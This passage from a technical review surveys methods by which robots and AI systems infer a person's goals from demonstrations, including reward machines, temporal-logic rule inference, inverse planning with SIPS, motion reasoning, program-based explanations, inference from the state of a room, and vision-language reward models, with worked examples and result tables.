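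In the patrol task, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates. Halving these perfectly five times would leave 36, the number of ways to rename the nodes and labels of the correct machine. With a sample of 200 candidates, the active method reached those 36 by length 13 in 96.6 per cent of trials. Random questions still left an average of 378 candidates.

| | All histories | Active questions |
|---|---|---|
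| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different choices | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for those pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The learned machine may differ from the true one, because the guarantee covers only behaviour. Shehab and colleagues call two machines *policy-equivalent* if they lead to the same choices after every possible history, and aim to find the smallest machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. Suppose the person with the coffee must sign a form whenever she takes the lift, but the lift in her building never works. A machine without the signing stage matches her behaviour but would fail in a building with a working lift. The rewards attached to the nodes are also ambiguous in the ways described earlier, and the learner needs a separate IRL step to estimate them.

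A person's behaviour can also change because she has learned something, even though the stage of the task is the same. If she finds a cupboard empty and goes to another one, her errand hasn't changed. Shehab and colleagues distinguish these two reasons for needing memory, and their method is meant for memory of the task. It also assumes exact knowledge of the demonstrator's choices and a small number of separate states, and they describe it as a foundation for practical systems.

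### Rules about whole trajectories

A reward machine can give rewards of any size at any stage, whereas a *temporal-logic specification* only separates trajectories that satisfy a rule from those that do not. For the errand, the rule might be "visit the coffee machine, then the office".

In an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava. If it has stepped in water, it must also cross a drying tile before it charges. The drying rule is

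H( (charging ∧ P water) → (¬water S drying) )

H means "at every time so far", P means "at some time so far", and S means "since". In words, whenever the robot charges after being in water, it must not have touched water since it was last on a drying tile.

To choose among rules, their method compares q, the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, with r, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. Among rules with q at least as large as r, the weight of a rule after N demonstrations is

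exp( N × [ q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)) ] )

A rule gains a lot of weight if demonstrators usually satisfy it and random actions rarely do. Suppose each trip in the coffee errand starts in the hall and lasts three moves, and that someone at either end of the corridor can only walk back to the hall. Five trips then give these weights:

| Rule | Chance under random moves | All five trips fetch coffee first | One trip visits the office first |
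|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the office | 0.75 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Visit both places in any order | 0.5 | 32 | 32 |
| Visit the machine, then the office | 0.25 | 1,024 | 28 |

If these are the only candidates, five correct trips give the full rule a probability of 97 per cent. One trip in the wrong order weakens the full rule without eliminating it, leaving it about as probable as the rule that ignores order.

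Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave the robot the rule about charging and lava, then five demonstrations of the complete task. It searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds and found exactly the drying rule. Because some rules imply others, it had to calculate r for only 172 of the candidates.

The robot can then join the two rules with "and", which requires it to satisfy both. Rewards are harder to combine safely because the result depends on their relative sizes and on the discount factor. Even a single learned reward can fail when the environment changes. A reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL kept the robot out of the lava on the original grid, but after the researchers removed one charging tile, the best route under the same reward went through the lava.

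Later work made the inference faster. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduced the computation needed from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turned the search into a series of smaller problems, each a matter of finding a small automaton consistent with labelled examples.

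Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, restrict the candidate rules to combinations of three kinds of clause: something must always hold, something must eventually happen, or one thing must happen before another. They do not need the dynamics, because they use the number of clauses in place of the probability of satisfying a rule by chance. When a demonstration satisfies two rules and one has an extra clause, the odds in favour of that rule over the other double. A demonstration that breaks a rule cancels the support from about four demonstrations that satisfy it.

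In the coffee errand, "visit both places, the machine first" has one more clause than "visit both places", so five correct trips favour it by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, the same ratio as in the table. The two methods differ if the only way from the hall to the office passes the coffee machine. Random trips then follow the order as well, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' method does not favour the rule that includes it. Counting clauses still doubles the odds with every trip, so the learner can wrongly conclude that the task requires an order that is due only to the building's layout.

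In both a simulated navigation task and a real table-setting task, the rules Shah and colleagues inferred were over 90 per cent similar to the true ones, measured by shared clauses. But demonstrations often leave it unclear whether the order matters. A teacher may always put out the dishes before the cutlery by convention or by coincidence. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) therefore have the robot plan with several possible rules, each with its own probability. Labelled failures can also help. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) extended the original method to learn from unacceptable examples, such as a table that the teacher rejects because the cutlery came first.

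All these rules use a vocabulary of events that someone has given the learner. If the vocabulary for the jar includes "wet lid" but not "warm lid", no rule can require the lid to be warm.

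## Inferring goals from plans that include detours and mistakes

A person on a long errand may walk past a key she needs, reach a locked door and go back. She made one mistake, in her plan, and every later step was sensible given what she knew at the time, but the Boltzmann rule treats each wasted step as a separate slip. *Inverse planning* takes the plan into account. For each candidate goal, the learner runs a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and works out how well the observed steps fit.

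### Comparing the cost of two plans

Early plan recognition systems mostly compared behaviour with a handwritten library of plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) replaced the library with a planner. They accepted a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contained the observed steps, so a single unnecessary step ruled out the true goal.

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave each goal a probability instead. The learner calls an ordinary planner twice for each goal. One call finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed steps, and the other finds the cheapest plan that does not. The difference is

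Δ = cost with the observed steps − cost without them

and a Boltzmann choice between the two kinds of plan gives

P(observed steps | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(α Δ))

where α again expresses trust in the demonstrator's competence. If the observed steps save effort on the way to a goal, Δ is negative and the goal gains support.

The method assumes that actions have certain effects, so suppose that a warm lid always opens and a cold one opens only with a rubber grip. Heating the lid costs 2, fetching the grip costs 3, and twisting the lid, wiping it with a sponge or putting the jar away costs 1, 2 or 1. The learner sees the person heat the lid. With α = 1 and equal priors, the result is:

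| Goal | Cheapest plan with heating | Cheapest plan without heating | Δ | Probability of heating | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the jar | Heat, twist: 3 | Fetch grip, twist: 4 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Clean the lid | Heat: 2 | Wipe: 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Put the jar away | Heat, put away: 3 | Put away: 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

A learner whose model omits that heat loosens lids again misjudges the goal. In its model, someone who heats the lid must still fetch the grip, so its Δ for opening the jar is 6 − 4 = 2, and it assigns that goal a probability of only 0.16.

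Now suppose the person also opens and shuts an empty drawer, at a cost of 1. No optimal plan for any of the three goals includes this, so the 2009 rule would reject all three. The 2010 rule keeps them, with probabilities of 0.46 for opening, 0.46 for cleaning and 0.08 for putting away. However, opening is no longer more probable than cleaning. For both goals, the lowest-cost alternative is now the same plan without the drawer, so the comparison no longer reflects that heating saved a trip to fetch the grip.

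An irreversible mistake causes a worse problem. If the person damages the lid so badly that it can't come off, no plan that includes this step opens the jar. The cost is then infinite and the probability of "open the jar" is zero, even though she was trying to open it.

### Demonstrators who plan a little at a time

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with failed plans by modelling how the demonstrator plans. The modelled demonstrator looks ahead for a while, settles on a promising intermediate state, and carries out the steps that lead there. She plans again when she reaches that state or when something unexpected happens.

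The model draws the length of each search at random. After exploring each state, the demonstrator continues with probability q, and she stops when she has "given up" r times. With the values used in most of the experiments, r = 2 and q = 0.95, she explores 38 states on average before acting. She chooses which state s to explore next with probability proportional to

exp(−f(s, g)/γ), where f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g)

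Here g is the goal, c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, and γ controls how random the search is. At the usual setting of γ = 0.1, a state that looks one step better than another is about 22,000 times as likely to come next. The demonstrator's mistakes therefore come mainly from stopping too soon and from trusting a rough estimate, such as a distance that ignores walls and locked doors.

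The learner reverses this process with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS):

1. It draws a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. When a new observation arrives, it extends only the plans that have run out or met an unexpected state.
3. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observation.
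4. The total weight on each goal, divided by the weight on all goals, is the learner's belief in that goal.

Suppose a learner has ten hypotheses about the demonstrator's plan for each of three gems in a maze, and the demonstrator turns left. If six of the blue-gem plans, three of the yellow and one of the red include that turn, and the observations contain no errors, the learner assigns a probability of 0.6 to blue being the goal, 0.3 to yellow and 0.1 to red. It never has to work out a complete policy for any gem.

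When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the algorithm can copy them and drop the rest. It can also bring back a discarded goal that has become plausible, or revise a plan from about the point where it stopped matching the observations.

In one maze, each key opens one door and then disappears. When the demonstrator picks up a key, SIPS first rates the yellow gem as her most likely goal. She then goes back for a second key, which she needs for the blue gem, and SIPS switches to blue. In another maze, she fails to reach the blue gem because she uses her first key on a door that brings her closer to it, without realising that she needed to collect two other keys. SIPS drops the red gem when she walks past its door, and infers that she wants the blue gem when she unlocks the first door on the way to it. The model allows for her mistake because it assumes that someone who wants the blue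 gem might stop searching for a plan too soon and use up the key.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goal in ten mazes, six of which contained a mistake. The correlation with their average judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Eight people are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap is large. In the first maze, Bayesian IRL still gave the yellow goal the highest probability after the demonstrator had turned back, because under the Boltzmann rule a person is fairly likely to undo her own steps at random.

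The main test used four kinds of task: a taxi carrying a passenger, the gem mazes, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacks on up to ten computer servers. The table gives the percentage of trajectories for which the true goal ranked first after a quarter and after three quarters of the trajectory. The "advance knowledge" version of Bayesian IRL was given in advance the states the demonstrators would visit, which no real observer could know.

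| Task | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 53, then 67 | 33, then 92 | 42, then 86 | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Gem mazes | 3 | About 10⁵ | 74, then 74 | 33, then 33 | 44, then 80 | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block words | 5 | About 10⁵ | 78, then 91 | 42, then 56 | 73, then 96 | 4.15 | 63.6 |
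| Server attacks | 20 | About 10³⁰ | 65, then 87 | 5, then 5 | 94, then 100 | 28.0 | 1,069 |

In the mazes and the server task, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing, because it could not finish solving the decision problem. The version with advance knowledge beat SIPS on all four tasks by the three-quarter mark. SIPS's main advantage is therefore making the computation feasible. It also tends to recognise goals earlier, except in the server task.

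The imperfect trajectories in this test came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes. A fairer check used 30 trajectories from each of five people. SIPS identified the goal in 79 per cent of their mazes and 73 per cent of their block words by the three-quarter mark, so it still worked reasonably well with human planners.

### Telling an intended result from a side effect

Some steps in a successful demonstration have results that the demonstrator doesn't care about. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. She may want the crackers in storage, or she may have moved the box only because it was in the bowl's way. The final state and the list of actions are the same in both cases.

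Huang and colleagues use the path of the moved object to decide. They compare two possible purposes of the move, "the box is in storage" and "the box is clear of the bowl's path", and calculate how efficiently the move served each one. If the box travels from s to q, the probability of its path under purpose g is proportional to

exp( −[cost of the actual path + cheapest cost from q to g − cheapest cost from s to g] )

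The expression in brackets measures the wasted effort. By the time the person puts the box down, it is both in storage and out of the way, so the middle term is zero. The rule then favours whichever result needed the longer move.

Two layouts illustrate this, assuming equal priors and one unit of effort for every 10 cm the box is moved. In the first, storage is 40 cm away, a 10 cm move would clear the bowl's path, and the person moves the box 42 cm. She wasted 0.2 units of effort if she wanted the box in storage and 3.2 if she only wanted it out of the way, so the odds are e^3, about 20 to 1, in favour of storage. In the second, storage is 15 cm away, a 20 cm move would clear the bowl's path, and she moves the box 21 cm. The odds are e^0.5, about 1.6 to 1, that she was clearing the way.

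The second result is rightly uncertain, because someone who wanted the box both in storage and out of the way would make the same move. Huang and colleagues assume that demonstrators try to make their purpose clear through their movements, but a person who is simply cooking dinner may not do this.

The kitchen videos show 96 demonstrations in a mock-up kitchen, four for each of 24 tasks. Each task was to cook either tomato soup or spam, and a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box blocked one of the two main steps. In half the tasks, the new position of the blocking object was also part of the goal. Software tracked the position and orientation of every object and split each video into segments in which one object moved. The "exact goal" column gives the share of videos for which a method found every part of the goal and added nothing. The last column covers only goals for the blocking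 object and gives an F1 score, which accounts for both missed and falsely added goals.

| Method | Exact goal | F1 for the blocking object |
|---|---|---|
| Everything true in the final frame | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Every result achieved along the way | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Graphical model of actions and goals | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Path efficiency, without "out of the way" as a purpose | 0.29 | 0.35 |
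| Full motion reasoning | 0.47 | 0.76 |

Measuring efficiency alone raised the exact-goal score only to 0.29, so most of the improvement comes from considering "out of the way" as a purpose. The two learned methods had fewer than 50 training videos, so they might do better with more. Even full motion reasoning got some part of the goal wrong in more than half the videos.

Huang and colleagues gave a real robot arm the goal inferred from a video in which a person moved a sugar box and cooked spam. In a different kitchen, the robot cooked the spam and left the sugar box alone because the box was not in the way.

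Motion reasoning can detect that one step helps a later one only when the first step makes room for the second. Heating a jar lid also makes a later step possible, but the lid's path across the kitchen contains no evidence of that.

### Explanations written as programs

The methods so far choose from a list of goals, or possible parts of a goal, that a person wrote. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) generates the candidates instead. Each candidate is a short Python program that takes a description of a scene and returns the subgoals for it. For the goal "put the large boxes on the shelf, then the small ones", the program finds the boxes in whatever scene the robot faces and lists where each should go.

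Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR) works in a loop. A vision-language model proposes programs based on the demonstration. A planner then calculates how sensible the demonstrator's behaviour would have been if each program were correct. The vision-language model then receives the programs with their scores and proposes better ones. Three rounds worked well in preliminary tests.

To score a program, the learner first works out which sequences of steps π fit the recording. It gives each of them the probability

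P(π | g) = exp(−0.05 × C(π)) / Σ exp(−0.05 × C(π′))

where g stands for the program's subgoals in this scene and the sum runs over the observed sequences and the alternatives that the planner finds. The cost C is the distance travelled plus 80 for every step. One pointless step therefore makes a sequence e⁴, or about 55, times less likely, even before counting the extra distance. The system doesn't score the exact path within a step, because doing so would mean solving a new planning problem at every moment of every demonstration.

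This approach needs no separate rule for obstacles. In one demonstration, the robot moves a green circle aside and then takes the one object of a different colour to the top-right corner. The program "move the odd-coloured object to the top right" does not have to mention the green circle, because the planner finds that the circle blocks the route, so moving it is not an unnecessary step.

Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR on 35 simulated tasks in which a robot rearranges coloured shapes on a flat table. Twenty-five were easy, such as "put every circle in the middle", and 10 were hard, such as moving the circles to the top right if the scene contains a triangle, and moving the boxes there if it does not. The baseline was the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompts but without the planner's feedback.

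On the easy tasks, with three demonstrations, the inferred programs succeeded in new scenes 59 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the baseline. On the hard tasks, RIR found the correct explanation more than 3.5 times as often as the baseline. In an informal survey, 23 people watched the same videos and wrote down what they thought the task was. RIR with three demonstrations did better than people who had seen one, but worse than people who had seen three.

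The success rates overstate how often RIR understood the task, because an explanation that is too specific can still pass. For example, a program that puts an object in the top-right corner satisfies the instruction "put it in a top corner". Zandonati and colleagues measured understanding separately by having another language model compare each program with the true one, and found that success was consistently more common than understanding.

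RIR also needs the full state of a two-dimensional world, a hand-built model of what each action requires and does, and a fixed vocabulary for describing where objects are.

### How much of the path the learner needs

RIR uses the whole demonstration to produce its answer, but an assistive robot has to guess the goal while the person is still working. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy grows as more of a trajectory is observed. Its simulated pedestrians each walked to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat, study or exercise. They had stable preferences and sometimes wrongly believed that certain places were closed.

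The table below compares three of the six methods tested on 480 trips. The inverse planner combined each pedestrian's past destinations with the Boltzmann rule for each step. One neural network also used past trips and had learned from labelled examples to infer preferences and beliefs. The other neural network used only the current path.

| Share of path seen | Inverse planning | Network with preferences and beliefs | Network with current path only |
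|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.2% | 31.7% | 23.5% |
| 50% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 60% | 38.1% | 40.6% | 30.2% |
| 90% | 67.7% | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Always guessing the pedestrian's most frequent destination was right 12.3 per cent of the time. Halfway through a trip, even the best of these methods was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. Routes to different places often share their first few streets, and the inverse planner becomes much more accurate only near the end, when few destinations still fit the route. The networks get slightly worse at the very end because they average over the whole path, which gives the final point little influence.

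The inverse planner also had the advantage that the simulated pedestrians took nearly the shortest route, as it assumed they would, which real people would not do so reliably. Accuracy also depends on the number of candidate goals. SIPS identified the right goal in 74 per cent of the gem mazes after only a quarter of the trajectory, but it had three goals to choose from, not 24.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

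Doering and colleagues' networks divide all their probability among the 24 known destinations, so they would predict one of these even for a pedestrian heading somewhere else. The experiment included no such trips. SIPS also assumes a finite set of goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as a limitation because people can pursue endlessly many.

In the jar example, suppose the learner in the first table never considered "open the jar". After the person heats the lid, the learner assigns probability 0.81 to "clean the lid" and 0.19 to "put the jar away". She then twists the lid off, which helps with neither goal. The cost-difference rule now gives cleaning a Δ of 1 and putting away a Δ of 3, so the learner's belief in cleaning rises to 0.85, even though cleaning is the wrong goal and cannot explain why she twisted the lid off.

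The probabilities before normalisation do indicate a problem. Averaged over the two goals, the probability of the observed steps falls from 0.31 to 0.16 after the twist, whereas it would have stayed at 0.73 under "open the jar". One remedy is to add a candidate called "something else" that gives the observed steps a probability of 0.5 whatever they are. Its posterior is then 0.61, which indicates that the list of goals is probably incomplete. The 0.5 is arbitrary, though. If it were much lower, the learner would miss the problem, and if it were much higher, the learner would give too much weight to "something else" even when the correct goal is on the list.

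RIR can add candidate explanations as it runs, but it can still settle on the wrong ones. In one of Zandonati and colleagues' examples, the task was to move the smallest object to the centre, and in the single demonstration this happened to be an orange triangle. None of the system's final ten explanations was correct, and nearly all the probability went to three of them: "place the triangle in the middle", "place all orange objects in the middle" and "place the orange triangle in the middle".

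In that scene, the three wrong explanations imply the same move as the right one, so the planner would have given all four the same score. A "something else" candidate would not have helped, because the wrong explanations fit the demonstration perfectly. After two more demonstrations in different scenes, almost all the probability moved to "place the smallest object by area in the middle".

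## Using context, language and teaching to narrow the possible goals

More demonstrations settled the case of the orange triangle, but a learner often gets just one. If the actions in it fit two goals equally well, the learner needs other evidence, such as the state of the room, knowledge of what people usually do, or signs that the demonstrator is trying to teach. Bayes' rule gives this evidence its own factor:

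P(goal | actions, context) ∝ P(goal | context) × P(actions | goal, context)

The worked jar example gave both goals the same prior probability. Suppose two slices of bread are next to the jar, and that people with bread out are four times as likely to want the jar open as to want its lid clean. The learner that doesn't know heat loosens lids had odds of 0.54 to 1 on "open the jar". The bread multiplies these odds by 4, so the probability it gives that goal rises from 0.35 to 0.68. It now favours the right goal, although it still can't explain the hot water. If there is a row of freshly washed jars instead, and this makes a clean lid four times as likely to be the goal as an open jar, the learner that does understand heat lowers its probability for "open the jar" from 0.69 to 0.36.

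The factor of 4 describes people in general, so it helps only if this woman is doing what people usually do. We can't tell from the bread whether she is.

### What a room reveals about the people who use it

Some context depends on the particular person. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already shaped a room to suit themselves by the time a robot starts work there. In their main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact after she has been walking around the room for some time, so the robot can infer that she doesn't want it broken.

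Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies maximum-causal-entropy IRL to a single observed state, s₀. The robot did not see what Alice did, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to that state:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

It then adjusts the reward weights θ to make s₀ more probable. Each adjustment averages the ones ordinary IRL would make for each history, weighted by that history's probability.

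Suppose half the convenient routes across a room would knock over a vase. Someone who doesn't care about the vase and picks among these routes at random has a 1/8 chance of leaving it intact after three trips, while someone who cares almost always leaves it intact. An intact vase is therefore about eight times as likely if the person cares. But if no sensible route goes near the vase, it survives either way and provides no evidence about whether the person cares.

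Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small simulated worlds against a robot that only follows its instructions and two that also avoid side effects. One of these two is penalised for any change to the room, and the other for changes that make other states harder to reach.

| Test | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
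| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery, when told to keep it running | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

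In the battery tests, the room had two batteries before Alice acted and one afterwards, and the train was running. RLSP inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would have left the room in nearly the same state. The robot still did the right thing, but in a room with batteries and no train, the same inferred reward could lead it to get rid of the batteries.

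The method assumes that the robot knows the dynamics and that someone has listed the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary when the robot observes only one state, since without the dynamics it can't easily tell what people caused from what would have happened anyway. In the jar example, only one sequence of actions leads to an open jar with a wet lid, so an uninformed learner that finds the jar in that state assigns 0.35 to "open the jar", just as it would if it had watched the actions.

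The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. If it greatly overestimates this in the apple test, it concludes that she hardly wanted apples, because she picked only two in all that time. Uncertainty about where she started can help, and it solved the problem of the faraway vase because the robot then considered histories in which she would have had to walk around the vase.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robot bodies by learning models that run backwards in time from the observed state. This version performed fairly well with a few observed states and sometimes imitated a skill from just one, but according to the paper, such states cannot completely replace other information about the reward. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as evidence within the same framework as a person's praise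 or punishment of a robot.

The vase is unbroken because of how Alice herself behaved, so it is evidence about her rather than about people in general. But it is mostly evidence about her lasting preferences, and we can't tell from it why she is crossing the room today. Shah and colleagues leave the problem of separating current tasks from lasting preferences to future work.

### Purposes proposed in words

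Language models can help when the demonstrator's goal is missing from the learner's list. For example, a model trained on text that includes advice about stuck lids can generate "open the jar" as a possible goal.

*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) uses two vision-language models. One generates possible intentions from a video, and the other selects from the best five. Unlike Rational Inverse Reasoning, it has no planner to check how well the actions would serve each candidate, so it relies on what the second model has learned.

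Both models were trained on IntentQA, a set of videos with questions about people's intentions and five possible answers to each. When the second model received the dataset's own answer options, it answered 85.15 per cent of the test questions correctly. People scored 78.49 per cent, and the best earlier system scored 57.64 per cent.

"Blind GPT", a language model that answers without the video, is a more revealing comparison. It scored 51.55 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So about half the questions can be answered from their wording and from what people usually intend, and the best earlier video system scored only six points higher. IntentVLM's much larger gain may come from better use of the video, but Rahimi and colleagues note that answer options can also allow shortcuts. Running the trained model without the video would help to distinguish between these explanations.

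The system did much less well when it had to produce the options itself. Rahimi and colleagues measured how many words its answers shared with the reference answers. On the test set, the two-step system scored 19.18, compared with 13.20 for a model fine-tuned to answer directly and 19.75 for a vision-language model without any fine-tuning. Proposing options and then selecting one therefore made up for most of the harm done by fine-tuning, but didn't improve on the original model. Shared words are also a crude measure of intention, since "loosen the lid" and "open the jar" can describe the same intention but have only "the" in common.

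Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person isn't deceiving anyone or pursuing something unattainable. Their assumption excludes the woman who heats a lid that heat can't loosen. Her case is also difficult for any system that relies on the usual purposes of actions, because everything she does looks normal until the lid fails to move.

Stating purposes in words can be useful even when the overall goal is known. *Act with Intent* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) uses a vision-language model as a teacher for robot policies. The teacher receives the task instruction, a video of a short segment of a demonstration and a summary of the actions, and generates a description of what that segment achieves. The policy learns to reproduce both the actions and the teacher's internal representation of their purpose. After training, it works without the teacher.

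On four simulated tasks, this raised one robot policy's average success rate from 64.3 to 84.7 per cent. Training the same policy to predict what would happen next, without the purpose, raised it only to 68.0. Most of the gain came from putting an object in a basket, where success rose from 36 to 96 per cent. The other three tasks improved by 4 to 12 points, and tasks on a real robot improved by an average of 6.7. The teacher's problem is much easier than the jar learner's because the instruction already contains the demonstrator's goal.

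### Scoring progress towards a stated goal

Vision-language models can also serve as reward functions. The model turns an image and a sentence such as "open the drawer" into lists of numbers, and the reward is the similarity S between the two lists. Training on demonstrations should make the similarity rise as the task advances. A simple way to do this is the *triplet loss*:

L = max(0, S(sentence, earlier frame) − S(sentence, later frame) + m)

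The loss is zero once the later frame matches the sentence better than the earlier one by at least the margin m.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate objectives, but have usually tested them with different networks and data. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) trained the same network, SigLIP2, with six objectives on the same 132 simulated robot demonstrations. They tested it on three tasks that were not in the training data: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. The middle column below shows how often the model identified which of two moments had the higher true reward. The last column shows how well its scores followed the order of frames in expert demonstrations, where 100 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

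| Training objective | Correct choice between two moments | Agreement with expert order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | −18 |
| Triplet loss | 68.9% | 63 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 61 |
| TCN, adapted to text | 65.9% | 60 |
| VIP, adapted to text | 58.1% | 32 |
| VIP, images and text | 56.1% | 29 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 34 |

The triplet loss narrowly outperformed the other objectives, and Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in this area may come from differences in data and networks. None of the objectives worked well on the door task, where agreement with the expert order ranged from −31 to 14 with the three camera views combined. Roy and colleagues call for methods better suited to tasks with several steps. However, the drawer task also requires reaching and then pulling, and the triplet loss scored 90 on it, so the number of steps may not fully explain the poor results on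 the door.

Training that treats every later frame as closer to the goal also counts mistakes as progress, such as when a robot drops the jar. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which the robot made a mistake.

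The progress score rises steadily within a stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again. If progress was v before a mistake that lasts L frames, and had been rising by α per frame, it falls by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame. For example, suppose progress is 0.4 and rising by 0.002 per frame when the robot drops a bottle, and the mistake lasts 50 frames. The score falls to 0.3. If the stage ends 50 frames later at a progress of 0.5, the score then has to rise by 0.004 per frame.

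The REMORA model keeps a small memory of earlier frames because similar frames can come from different stages. It gives a probability to each possible level of progress. When several levels are plausible, it picks the one closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 points on a scale of 100, against 3.5 for an earlier system, SARM, trained on the same scores. REMORA's estimates were much smoother, but SARM's followed the correct order slightly better, with a correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. On the parcel task, REMORA's error was 1.1 points and SARM's was 1.8. Only one of the 196 parcel test recordings contained a mistake, against 25 of the 120 bottle recordings, so the parcel result provides almost no evidence about recovery from mistakes. All the recordings end in success.

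These models measure progress towards a goal that somebody has already chosen. Marking a dropped bottle as a mistake depends on knowing that the robot was meant to store it. If someone put a bottle aside on purpose, a model trained on this task would probably score that as a setback.

### Attempts that failed

Eighteen-month-old children can infer a goal from a failed attempt. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) try to do the same with GPT-5 and use the result to train a simulated humanoid robot.

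The method, TRACC, starts from one video of a person failing at something, such as a jump onto a box. Software recovers the person's movements and adapts them to the robot's body. GPT-5 receives frames from the video, infers the intended outcome, proposes three reward functions for it, and estimates a window of time in which the attempt starts to go wrong. The robot then trains with the reward

r = r_task + λ r_track

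where r_task rewards the intended outcome and r_track rewards copying the person. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and drops to zero shortly before a release time, which training picks at random from GPT-5's window. After that, the robot has to finish the task without guidance from the video.

Idrees and Choi wrote the criteria for success themselves and did not use the ones GPT-5 generated.

| Task | What counted as success | Success rate |
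|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | Hit it at 2 m/s or more, then stay upright for 2 seconds | 99.3% |
| Kick a football | Ball in the goal, then stay upright for 2 seconds | 100% |
| Backflip | Turn fully upside down, land on both feet, stay upright for 2 seconds | 41.7% |
| Jump onto a box | Both feet on top, upright for 2 seconds | 75.8% |
| Handstand | Both hands down and feet well above the hips for half a second | 56.3% |
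| Walk along a log | Cover at least 1 metre without falling | 100% |

Robots trained on the inferred reward alone stayed upright in almost every trial but succeeded at none of the six tasks. The beginning of a failed attempt therefore provided something useful that a correct description of the goal did not.

GPT-5 was less reliable at identifying where the attempts went wrong. For the handstand, it placed the failure at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot did best when it followed the video until about 6.7 seconds. The movement that looked like a failure was still worth copying because by then the person was upside down with both hands on the floor, and the robot only had to hold the position.

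Turning upside down contributed only 0.05 to the inferred reward for the backflip, so when the guidance ended early, the robot jumped backwards and landed without flipping. This resembles the jar learner's mistake because the reward gave too little weight to the part that mattered.

The experiment is weak evidence about inferring purposes in general. Idrees and Choi chose videos in which the start was useful and the goal was achievable, and most people would name the usual goal of someone running at a football. They also kept whichever of the three rewards led to the most successes, so their own understanding of the goal probably influenced that choice. A harder test would include people with unusual aims, such as someone practising how to fall.

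### Demonstrations meant to teach

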